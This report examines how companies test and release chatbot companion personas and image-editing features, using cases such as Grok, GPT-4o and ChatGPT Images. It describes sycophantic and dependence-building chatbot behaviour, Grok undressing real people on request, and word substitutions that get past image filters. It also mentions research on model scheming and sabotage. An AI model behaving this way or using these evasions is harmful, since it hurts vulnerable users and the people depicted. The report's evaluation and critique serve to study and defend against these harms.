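# Release practices and safety evaluation for companion and image-generation features in consumer chatbots

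## What are companion and image-generation features, and what harms can they cause?

A consumer chatbot is an app or website where people talk with a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Early chatbots answered questions and drafted emails, but developers have since added more personal features. A companion persona is a chatbot character with a stable personality, often with an avatar, a voice and a memory, that a company offers for friendship, romance or role-play. An image-generation feature makes pictures from a written description, and many also edit photos that users upload. Some companion personas have their own apps, but many of these features are now part of general-purpose products that people use for homework or recipes, so a new feature can reach a very large audience on its first day.

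### Who offers these features, and to how many people

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are chatbots that can also create and edit images. Meta builds its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp and Instagram, where users can also chat with AI characters. xAI's chatbot, Grok, generates images, edits photos and has offered animated companion characters since July 2025. Replika is a companion app in which a user typically has one long relationship with one character. Character.AI instead lets users write the characters. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI, puts the number of these characters in the tens of millions.

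xAI has changed hands and names. Elon Musk and eleven researchers founded it in March 2023. In March 2025 it took over the company that runs X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and in February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought the whole. The business became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October, after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" when they mean AI. Grok's photo editing and its companions both date from the years when the company was still xAI. One owner therefore builds the model, runs the chatbot and operates the network on which many of Grok's pictures circulate.

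Most figures for these audiences come from the companies, which do not all count the same thing. OpenAI announced more than one billion active users on 31 July 2026, a total that covers ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and a workplace product (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*). By late September it was citing 1.2 billion weekly users (The News in Data, *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 28 October that the Gemini app had one billion users (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) identifies these as monthly users, a looser standard than weekly users. Meta claimed a billion monthly users for Meta AI in May 2025 and, as of October 2026, had given no total since.

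Grok is much smaller, with 117 million monthly users in March 2026, according to SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing. The News in Data notes that the filing does not explain how it counts people who use Grok inside X. Outside estimates can also differ considerably from the companies' own. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026, while Google announced 900 million that month.

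These are all totals for whole products, so they are upper limits on how many people chat with a persona or upload a photo for editing, and the real number could be far lower. The figures for companions are older. Liao and colleagues, citing a market-research site, write that Character.AI reported over 20 million monthly users by 2024. They also write that 72% of US adolescents have used AI companions, a figure that comes from a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media. It includes teenagers who tried one only once, so it shows little about how many use them regularly.

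Character.AI announced on 12 October that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision (Character.AI Team, 2026, *An Update on Character.ai*). The service was still running, but the company said it would wind the service down if it received no workable bid. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", and Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property.

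### What goes into a companion persona

A companion persona runs on a general-purpose language model that could also be used to write a cover letter. On every turn, the product's software assembles a block of text and the model produces a continuation. The block begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. These instructions give the character a name, a back story and a way of talking, and set any limits the developer wants. The rest of the block is the conversation so far, or as much of it as fits.

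The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so the software creates the appearance of memory. It saves facts from earlier chats, such as an exam on Thursday or a quarrel with a sister, picks out the ones that seem relevant and pastes them into the block again. A speech program then reads the reply aloud in the character's voice, and an animated avatar moves to match.

Some products reward continued use with features such as streaks for daily visits, an affection score, or outfits and scenes that unlock at higher levels. These rewards give users a reason to come back whether or not the last conversation helped them, and they can work against safeguards meant to encourage users to log off and call a friend.

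### How an image model makes and edits a picture

Most image models work by removing noise, or random speckle. In training, the developer adds varying amounts of noise to a huge collection of captioned pictures and trains a neural network to estimate that noise, given the caption. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and runs the network repeatedly. Each pass removes a little noise, guided by the user's description, until a picture emerges of, for example, "a red bicycle against a white wall". Other models build the picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.

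Editing adds one more input, the uploaded photo, which the software turns into numbers and gives to the model with the instruction. The model keeps what the instruction leaves alone (ideally the face, the pose and the room) and generates the rest. If a user asks for a green coat in place of a black one, only the coat should change. Nudification, the use of AI to alter a picture of a real person so that they appear undressed or nearly so, relies on the same ability. The model has no information about the body under the clothes, so it generates a plausible one. The result is false, but anyone who knows the person will still recognise them.

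Editing therefore raises an especially serious question of consent. From text alone, a model can draw a good likeness mainly of people whose names and faces were common in its training data, which in practice means famous people. In January 2024 sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 45 million views before it was removed. The news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members used tools such as Microsoft's Designer and misspelt words to get past the filters. An editing tool needs only one photo to produce a likeness of anyone, and the person in the photo has accepted no terms of service and may never learn that the edit exists. The software also cannot determine from the photo alone whether the subject is the user, a friend who agreed to the joke or a stranger.

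People were already paying for fake nudes of real people before the large chatbots could make them. When the word "deepfake" appeared in 2017, making one meant gathering many pictures of a face and training a model on them. By 2023, boys in a Spanish town could use a website to make fake nudes of at least 20 local girls aged 11 to 17. South Korean police counted more than 800 sex crimes involving deepfakes in the first nine months of 2024, up from 156 in 2021, and most of the victims and most of the offenders were teenagers. Grok's image editing brought the practice to a major social network in late 2025.

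### Harm in one output and harm across a conversation

Some harms, called content harms here, lie in a single picture or reply. The gravest is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual imagery of children, including AI-generated imagery where the law covers it. Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or intimate pictures of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. A nudified photo of a school classmate falls into both categories. Sexual material that reaches a minor is also a content harm, even though the same text might be permissible for an adult. To distinguish minors from adults, a company needs age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age, such as a self-declared birthday, an estimate based on behaviour, or a check of identity documents.

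Relational harms build up over one conversation or over months of them. A lonely user can come to depend on the character and see less of other people. The character can agree with each new step in a user's developing delusion. When a teenager hints at suicide, it can respond warmly without ever directing them to help. Families have sued Character.AI over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it.

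Companion characters can reinforce a user's bleak thoughts partly because each reply depends on the conversation so far. A character that has agreed with a bleak thought five times is more likely to agree the sixth time. Training can also encourage agreement, because developers tune models partly on people's ratings and people tend to like agreement.

To test for content harms, a tester typically sends a list of forbidden requests, one at a time, and a reviewer or a program marks each answer as acceptable or not. This catches a model that writes sexual material about a child, but it can miss relational harm because the meaning of a reply may depend on earlier messages. For example, the opening hours of a footbridge are harmless information unless the person asking has spent ten messages describing a wish to die. Sometimes the harm also comes from what a reply leaves out. A filter that looks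 for bad sentences will not flag a kind, patient reply that should have included a crisis line but didn't.

Liao and colleagues built a multi-turn test, which scores whole conversations instead of single replies. They had a language model play six troubled people, including a teenage boy and an elderly widow, in 20-turn conversations with public chatbots. In half of the 960 conversations the simulated person had passing thoughts of suicide, and in the other half an explicit plan. At the earlier stage, companion apps offered about 60% as much non-judgmental listening as general-purpose chatbots, but their rate of referral to crisis help was only 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for general-purpose chatbots. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief or discouraging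 human contact.

I would not lean on the exact percentages.

A model grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, assigned all the labels by scoring the chatbots' outputs against a written rubric. OpenAI also made GPT-5.5, one of the chatbots tested. Six outside experts reviewed the rubric's definitions, but reviewing definitions does not verify the labels. Moderate grading errors would not close the gap in crisis referrals.

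Even a 20-turn conversation is short compared with a year-long relationship, and Liao and colleagues leave dependence over longer conversations to future work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. That increase is probably a good sign for a spreadsheet helper, but for a companion persona it could reflect satisfaction or growing dependence, and message counts alone don't show which. The analysis also excludes users under 18.

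### Models, features and the time of testing

A feature is the product the public uses, which combines a model (the trained network) with a system prompt, memory, filters, age limits, a price and a place where its output appears. The same image-editing model can power a private app and a reply button on a social network, but these are different features with different risks, because the reply button publishes its results to an audience. The law can also treat them differently. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, including X, to analyse the dangers their services pose to society, a duty known as systemic-risk assessment.

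The most common filter is the safety classifier, a separate model that labels prompts, images or replies as allowed or not and can block them. A developer can set it too loosely or too tightly. Setting it too tightly causes over-refusal, where the classifier blocks requests that the developer's own rules allow, such as a request for a swimwear advertisement or a novel's love scene.

Outsiders often cannot tell which layer of a finished feature caused a failure. Liao and colleagues tested three Character.AI personas on the service's default model: a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader". The share of conversations with at least five harmful behaviours ranged from 85% for the friend to 92.5% for the therapist. This small spread might point to a shared cause, but the researchers say they cannot separate the effects of system prompts from those of training or product design with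 their data. The developer is better placed to find the cause because it can compare how the model behaves with and without each layer.

Pre-release evaluation covers the tests a developer runs on a model or feature before the public can use it. It often includes red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system produce harmful output. Some developers publish the results in a system card or model card, which reports a product's tests, risks and safeguards. At this stage testers choose the inputs, and a bad result can still stop the launch. Monitoring after release uses real requests, user complaints and blocked prompts. It reveals uses that testers didn't anticipate, but someone may already have been hurt by then.

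A good result before launch also becomes outdated as the product changes. Liao and colleagues point out that companion apps change their models without public version numbers, so their own findings describe the products as they stood between May and July 2026. The stages before and after launch can overlap too. In the first two weeks of November 2025, xAI quietly ran Grok 4.1 on live traffic and compared its replies with those of the earlier model in blind pairs. It used this feedback from members of the public to adjust the model before announcing it on 17 November.

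## How does a company decide that such a feature is ready to release?

A trial on live traffic, like the one xAI ran with Grok 4.1, usually comes late in the release process. The company first writes down what the product may and may not produce. Staff test the model against those rules and then, ideally, test the finished feature with its own system prompt, filters and age limits. Someone reviews the results and decides whether to launch. The company may release the feature to a small group of users first, and may also publish a system card. After launch, staff watch for problems and withdraw the update if necessary.

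OpenAI published the most candid company account of these steps, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after withdrawing an update to ChatGPT. xAI describes its process in its model cards and in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a policy on severe risks. Much of what the public knows about actual launch decisions comes from employees and advisers who talked to reporters.

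### The steps, and who documents them

Testers need written rules to tell which outputs count as failures. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and xAI publishes an acceptable use policy. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) also describes a "basic refusal policy", under which Grok should decline requests that show a clear intent to do severe, imminent harm to others. Companies keep other rules internal. Meta's rules for what its chatbots could say to children became public in August 2025 because Reuters obtained the document, and Meta confirmed it was genuine. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

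The company then tests the model. In spring 2025 OpenAI ran question sets on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and had experienced staff talk to each new model at length. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers to questions about topics such as suicide and health. xAI sends its text models several thousand forbidden requests in six languages, and a second model judges whether Grok refused. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a failure rate of 0.00 on this test, and at most 0.02 when the request includes a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around the model's training. Because xAI's tests use only single requests, they can miss relational harm.

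In an automated audit reported in the same card, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of chat scenarios, down from 33% for Grok 4.1. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, however, the rate was 32%, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI calls the increase a side effect of better instruction-following. The published audit did not include any companion's system prompt, but the result suggests that a refusal score for the plain model may not apply to a character with its own instructions.

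Testing the finished feature would show whether it is ready to release. OpenAI documents such tests in system cards devoted to its image features, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the card for its successor, *ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026). The later card describes a monitor that checks the user's input and then the picture before the user sees it. In the same card, OpenAI reports that it studied how harms arise in production and rebuilt its evaluation around them. Google publishes model cards for its Gemini models, including image models. The Grok 4.20 card mentions that Grok can call Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, on its website and on X, but it reports no tests of the resulting pictures.

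xAI's framework sets two numerical criteria for the launch review. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. Grok 4 scored 43% on MASK. Reviewers also consider how well the safeguards work, and xAI says the expected benefits of a release may outweigh a risk found by a benchmark. Neither criterion covers image editing, so a model could meet both even if its attached image editor digitally undresses anyone on request.

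The framework's scope partly explains this gap. xAI wrote it to comply with a California law that defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework covers more than that minimum, but its two main categories are malicious use (mainly weapons and cyberattacks) and loss of control over the AI. Intimate images and emotional dependence do not fit well into either category.

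Companies can limit a rollout in several ways. OpenAI runs A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. xAI says it may restrict some functions to trusted partners or give businesses different features from those in its mobile apps.

After launch, xAI relies heavily on X to spot risks. In its framework, xAI describes Grok's public replies there as a way to notice problems and respond quickly, and staff also monitor what X users post about Grok. This can work for a reply that thousands of people see, but it is much less useful for a private conversation with a companion. xAI acknowledges in the framework that private use limits the value of reports from outsiders.

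### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI went through most of these steps in April 2025 and still released a model that it withdrew within days. GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April the company finished rolling out an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they want to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI linked this behaviour to risks for mental health and to emotional over-reliance, a harm that also worries critics of companion personas.

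The fault arose in reinforcement learning, a training stage in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write high-scoring ones. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The model's memory of earlier chats sometimes made the problem worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

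OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test could hardly have caught the model's sycophancy, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model echoes the user's mood or views, but that work had not yet reached the people who decided on launches.

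Before launch, a few of the staff who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. None of them flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI gave the good metrics more weight than the unease of a few experienced people and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Monitoring worked better than the tests had. Staff watched early use for two days, and late on Sunday 27 April they changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A text model is relatively easy to roll back. Withdrawing an image editor prevents new pictures, but the ones already made can keep circulating.

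OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat personality, deception, reliability and hallucination (invented facts) as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

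OpenAI published this list within a week of the rollback, so it is a statement of intent, not evidence of how later launches went. The company also admitted it had been slow to recognise how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. This matters for all general-purpose chatbots, because users can treat one as a companion even if the developer has not tested it as one.

### Grok's companions and Grok Imagine

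xAI had drawn criticism for releasing image tools with few limits well before 2025. When Grok gained its first image generator in August 2024, using an outside model called Flux, the main worry was fake pictures of politicians before the US election. Fortune (2024) quoted the civil rights lawyer Alejandra Caraballo, who called the tool "reckless" and "irresponsible".

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, and within days it added animated companions to the Grok app. The best known was Ani, an anime-style woman. According to Lawfare, users under 18 could open these sexualised characters. On 17 July, Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Grok 4 had no system card, although xAI said it had run tests internally. In August xAI released Grok Imagine, which had a "spicy" mode for more sexual material.

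The Grok 4 card is dated 20 August 2025, after all three launches. It describes filters that reject requests involving self-harm or CSAM, and it reports how often the text model refused harmful requests, lied or gave in to a user's wrong answer. It contains no tests of Ani, the other companions or Grok Imagine. Later cards follow the same pattern, although xAI now publishes them sooner.

| Product | Release | Date of safety card | What the card tests |
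|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Text model |
| Companions | July 2025 | No public card known | – |
| Grok Imagine | August 2025 | No public card known | – |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | Text model |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Text model |
| Image 2.0 | 7 August 2026 | No public card known | – |

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reuses the single-request refusal test from the Grok 4 card. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.5 six days before the date on its card. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is considerably longer than the earlier ones and has a section on mental health. It gives a failure rate of 0.5% on prompts about self-harm, in a test that includes some longer conversations, and of 0.0% on child safety.

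Those are good figures, but when xAI published them, the model was available mainly to programmers and office workers, and the company planned to bring it to the consumer apps and X later. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) describes the same order of release for the next model. Neither card reports tests of companion personas or generated images.

xAI kept extending its image tools in the meantime. eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* (2026) covered an upgrade in early February, while regulators were investigating Grok's sexualised pictures of real people. The August announcement, xAI's *Image 2.0* (2026), advertises precise edits and the ability to combine up to five uploaded pictures, and ranks the model second in the world at image editing. It mentions no safety tests. Combining pictures gives testers more to check, since a user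 could take a face from one photo and a body or setting from another.

PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* reports that SpaceX's 2026 filing for its share offering lists Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes among the risks to the business and mentions lawsuits already filed. Investors can learn from the filing that these modes could cost the company money, but not how xAI tested them.

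*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin (Washington Post, 2 February 2026), gives the fullest account of what went on inside xAI. It draws on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, among others. Two sources said that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

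The headcount covers only the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so it does not include everyone who might have worked on sexual images. A small group of senior staff oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. That same month, xAI built its image-editing tools into X. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact.

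Other details in the report suggest that sexual content was a deliberate part of the product. xAI originally told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but that had changed by summer 2025. One worker on the image generator, who saw the requests as part of the job, had the impression that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone. In meetings, Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking with the chatbot.

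The instructions for Ani and another Grok companion encourage the dependence that a relational test should check for. Ani's instructions, which Siddiqui and colleagues obtained from the source code of Grok's website, were to be extremely jealous and possessive and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". The other companion's instructions were to leave users "wanting more right now". After the scandal over Grok's images, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for building models that detect abuse and threats to child safety.

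### OpenAI's plan for adult content

OpenAI, by contrast, announced a similar product first and then failed to get it ready. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. Critics objected at once. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, describes Altman's defiant defence of the decision.

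OpenAI's plan for an adult mode depended on telling adults from minors. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports a 12% error rate for the company's age-detection tools. If that means 12% of minors passed as adults, 120,000 of every million teenage users could have reached the erotic material. The company's advisers also warned that erotic chats could make adults emotionally dependent or lead to compulsive use, and one warning included the phrase "sexy suicide coach". Better age checks would not address these concerns about adults.

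OpenAI twice postponed the launch of erotic chats in ChatGPT. It put the plan on hold indefinitely in late March 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). The company could still launch the feature later, but it gave no new date.

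OpenAI's decision may partly reflect what it learned from GPT-4o, since this time the people with misgivings prevailed before the feature reached any users. Investors had also objected, and The Next Web counts the decision as OpenAI's third product reversal in a week, after it shut down its video app Sora and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney fell through. OpenAI was already cutting back, so it had less reason to defend a controversial feature. The reporting does not show how much its own launch criteria mattered.

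### What independent evaluators examine

Outside evaluators could in principle run the feature tests that companies leave out, and several now have unusually deep access to the labs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

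These evaluators' published work on the labs' models mostly concerns dangers other than those of companion and image features. Apollo studies whether models deceive the people in charge of them. Its *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that covered strategic deception, scheming (pursuing hidden goals) and sabotage. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they monitor AI inside the company. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically and did not tie it to product launches, so it does not check whether a particular feature is ready. Transluce and Goodfire may still look at companion or image features under the new agreements, but the announced arrangement does not commit them to it.

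OpenAI's earlier arrangements had a similar focus. In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's collection of companies' answers to its questions, OpenAI said that government AI safety institutes and independent labs had tested early versions of its o3 model for "key risks". For GPT-5, OpenAI said that outsiders assessed long-running autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. xAI also gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20. They tested a range of subjects, with a focus on catastrophic risk, and checked for deception and scheming.

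There is a reasonable case for this division of labour, since a test for hidden goals or sabotage may need a model's private reasoning or unreleased versions, which only the developer can provide, whereas anyone with an account can try a companion or an image editor. The drawback is that outsiders normally have to wait for the launch before they can test these features. Singapore's regulator and FAR.AI tested companion apps that were already public. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which examined Grok's app, website and account on X and rated the overall risk "unacceptable", is dated 22 January 2026, six months after Ani's release.

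## How is an image generator tested before release?

Outsiders usually get access only after launch, so most of the evidence that an image feature is ready comes from the developer's own tests. Testers write requests that the product should block, run them and count the harmful pictures it produces. It is much harder to infer from this count what will happen with millions of real users. Testing for sexual images of children also poses a legal problem, because generating such an image can be a crime even during a test.

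### Building the test

Testers start from the developer's content rules and write a set of prompts for each category of harm, such as sexual content, hate, violence or self-harm. The prompts in each category should range from blunt to disguised. A tester might ask for a nude outright, then for a woman in soaked, transparent fabric, then for the same picture as a "medical illustration". To measure over-refusal, the set also needs requests that look suspicious but are allowed under the rules, such as a Renaissance nude for an art-history lesson.

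Some test prompts should be innocent, because a model can add sexual content that nobody requested. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) lists "over-sexualization" as a test category separate from explicit sexual content. The company's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), for a model that makes and edits video, likewise separates deliberate misuse from failures during harmless use.

A fixed list contains only the tricks its writers thought of, so developers add red-teaming. For Omni Flash, specialists from outside the development team looked for weaknesses by hand, and automated red-teaming searched for more at a larger scale. A person might notice that the model refuses "see-through" but accepts "sheer", and a program can then try thousands of similar substitutions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes turning human red-teamers' work into automated tests,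 which lets staff repeat old attacks on each new version.

Uploaded photos need their own tests, since a harmless picture and a harmless-looking instruction can be harmful together. "Put her in a bikini" is harmless when applied to a drawing of a mermaid but harmful when applied to a classmate's school portrait. A thorough test would pair many kinds of photo with many instructions, using photos of consenting adults or invented faces. It would also include series of small edits, each acceptable by itself, and requests that combine several photos.

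OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises outside developers to consider misuse as early as possible, especially if their product has features such as uploads or image editing. For its own image generator, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists a check that analyzes the uploaded picture and the prompt together, meant to catch malicious edits. The safeguards listed in the Images 2.0 card, five months earlier, did not include this check.

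### Scoring with and without the filters

Testers score the whole product and also the model without its safety classifiers, because a single score for the product doesn't show how much the model and the classifiers each contribute to safety.

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 before release in April 2026 by running prompts written to produce forbidden images. A grader model judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI then determined which of the violating images its prompt check and its image check would have blocked. It tested both a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request before generating an image.

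| Images 2.0 | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke the rules, before filtering | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 | 222 |
| Caught by the image check | 598 | 357 |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 | 406 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

With both checks in place, the two modes produce violating images at almost the same rate, but standard mode depends more on the checks. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture, so it produced far fewer violating images in the first place. If both checks failed, or if OpenAI offered the model somewhere without them, more than a fifth of these prompts would produce a violating image in standard mode, compared with about one in fifteen in thinking mode.

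The filters missed 12.5% of the violating images in thinking mode, compared with 3.9% in standard mode, probably because the model had already dealt with the obvious cases and left the filters with the subtle ones. Since a filter's score depends on the model it is attached to, a developer that changes the model should test the filter again.

The table also shows why the denominator of a percentage matters. In standard mode, the same 27 pictures are 3.9% of the violating images and 0.87% of all images. Both figures are correct, but the second makes the problem look smaller.

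### Leaks and over-refusals

A filter can fail in two ways, each with its own rate. The leak rate here is the share of forbidden requests that result in the user seeing a harmful picture. The over-refusal rate is the share of allowed requests that the product blocks.

A classifier typically scores each picture on how likely it is to break the rules, and the developer picks the score at which blocking starts. A lower threshold blocks more nudified photos but also more ordinary beach photos. A better classifier can reduce both missed violations and wrongful blocks. For any given classifier, though, reducing one usually increases the other, so the developer has to choose which error to accept more of.

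In a forum post titled *Nano Banana Pro*, after the Google image model, a user from the lingerie and sleepwear industry complained that the filters kept blocking ordinary product pictures. One complaint does not show how often this happens, and a cautious company would want a strict filter for lingerie. Still, the user had a real business reason for the request and says the tool had reduced the need for photo shoots.

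A leak rate is hard to interpret without an over-refusal rate, because a product that refused every request would have a leak rate of zero. OpenAI's 2025 addendum included measures of both. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give detailed leak rates but no over-refusal rate, so readers cannot tell whether an improvement came from a better filter or just a stricter one.

### Figures from OpenAI, Google and xAI

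The Images 2.5 card, from September 2026, covers two versions of the model, called Sunburst and Flare, and compares them with Images 2.0 on the same prompts. These are the shares of forbidden requests that ended in a harmful picture, for all prompts and for selected categories:

| Category | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
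| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

Sexual prompts have one of the lowest leak rates, but that rate depends heavily on the filters. With Sunburst, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts and 10.4% produced a safe picture, whereas 90.4% of political prompts produced a safe picture. A fault in the filters would therefore probably do the most damage in the sexual category.

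OpenAI notes that none of the differences in leak rates is statistically significant, so the apparent improvement over Images 2.0 is uncertain. The card does not give the number of prompts, but the smallest set that fits all the percentages for sexual content is 193 prompts, with one leak for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0. A drop from four leaks to one could easily be chance.

The April and September results are also hard to compare. Images 2.0 leaked on 0.87% of the images in the standard-mode test from its own April card, and on 1.64% of the prompts in the September test. The later prompts may have been harder, the grading may have been stricter, or the system may have changed. A leak rate depends on the test as well as the product, so two companies' rates would be comparable only if they used the same test.

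The card gives no separate result for edits of uploaded photos, which is its biggest gap for this report's main case. The "other" category combines compromising depictions of real people and image-based requests with jailbreaks and religious satire, and some nudification attempts may also count as sexual content. The card therefore doesn't show how often Images 2.5 undresses a real person when someone uploads a photo and asks it to. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for the next version, Images 2.6, which came out on 4 November.

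Google publishes much less about safety results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) reports detailed picture-quality scores from people's side-by-side comparisons, with margins of error. For safety, it lists the kinds of work done, including automated tests, specialist red-teaming, checks by evaluators outside the development team and a review before release. It gives no leak rate, over-refusal rate or number of safety prompts.

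The card refers readers to the underlying model for more detail. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that the underlying model met the company's child-safety thresholds for launch, and that a manual review found the losses in automated tests were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". This is somewhat reassuring, but a result for the base model does not show what the image version will do with a photo of a real person.

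For video, the Omni Flash card also has no safety figures, but it records that Google DeepMind launched the model with restrictions on its ability to change what people say in existing videos, while the company studied how to offer that ability safely. A company can therefore hold back one risky function without delaying the whole product. xAI could in principle have done the same with edits to photos of real people.

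xAI has no known public safety figures for Grok Imagine, only the quality ranking in its August 2026 announcement. Google's card happens to include an earlier xAI model, Grok Imagine Image Pro, in its quality comparisons. It scored 989 for general editing, against 1,047 for Google's own model without web search. A rival has therefore published a measure of how well xAI's editor follows instructions, but xAI has not published one of how often it follows harmful ones.

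### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 forbidden prompts and gets no harmful pictures. The true leak rate could still be above zero, since the tester may have been lucky. If the true rate is p, the chance of a clean result in n independent tests is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, statisticians set that chance at 5%:

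(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an image generator produces no failures in 1,000 tests, its true failure rate may still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

The 0.00% leak rate for extremism in the Images 2.5 card is weak evidence that the product handles extremism especially well. The smallest set that fits the percentages in that category is 39 prompts. If the test used 39, the true leak rate on such prompts could still be over 7%, several times the card's overall rate.

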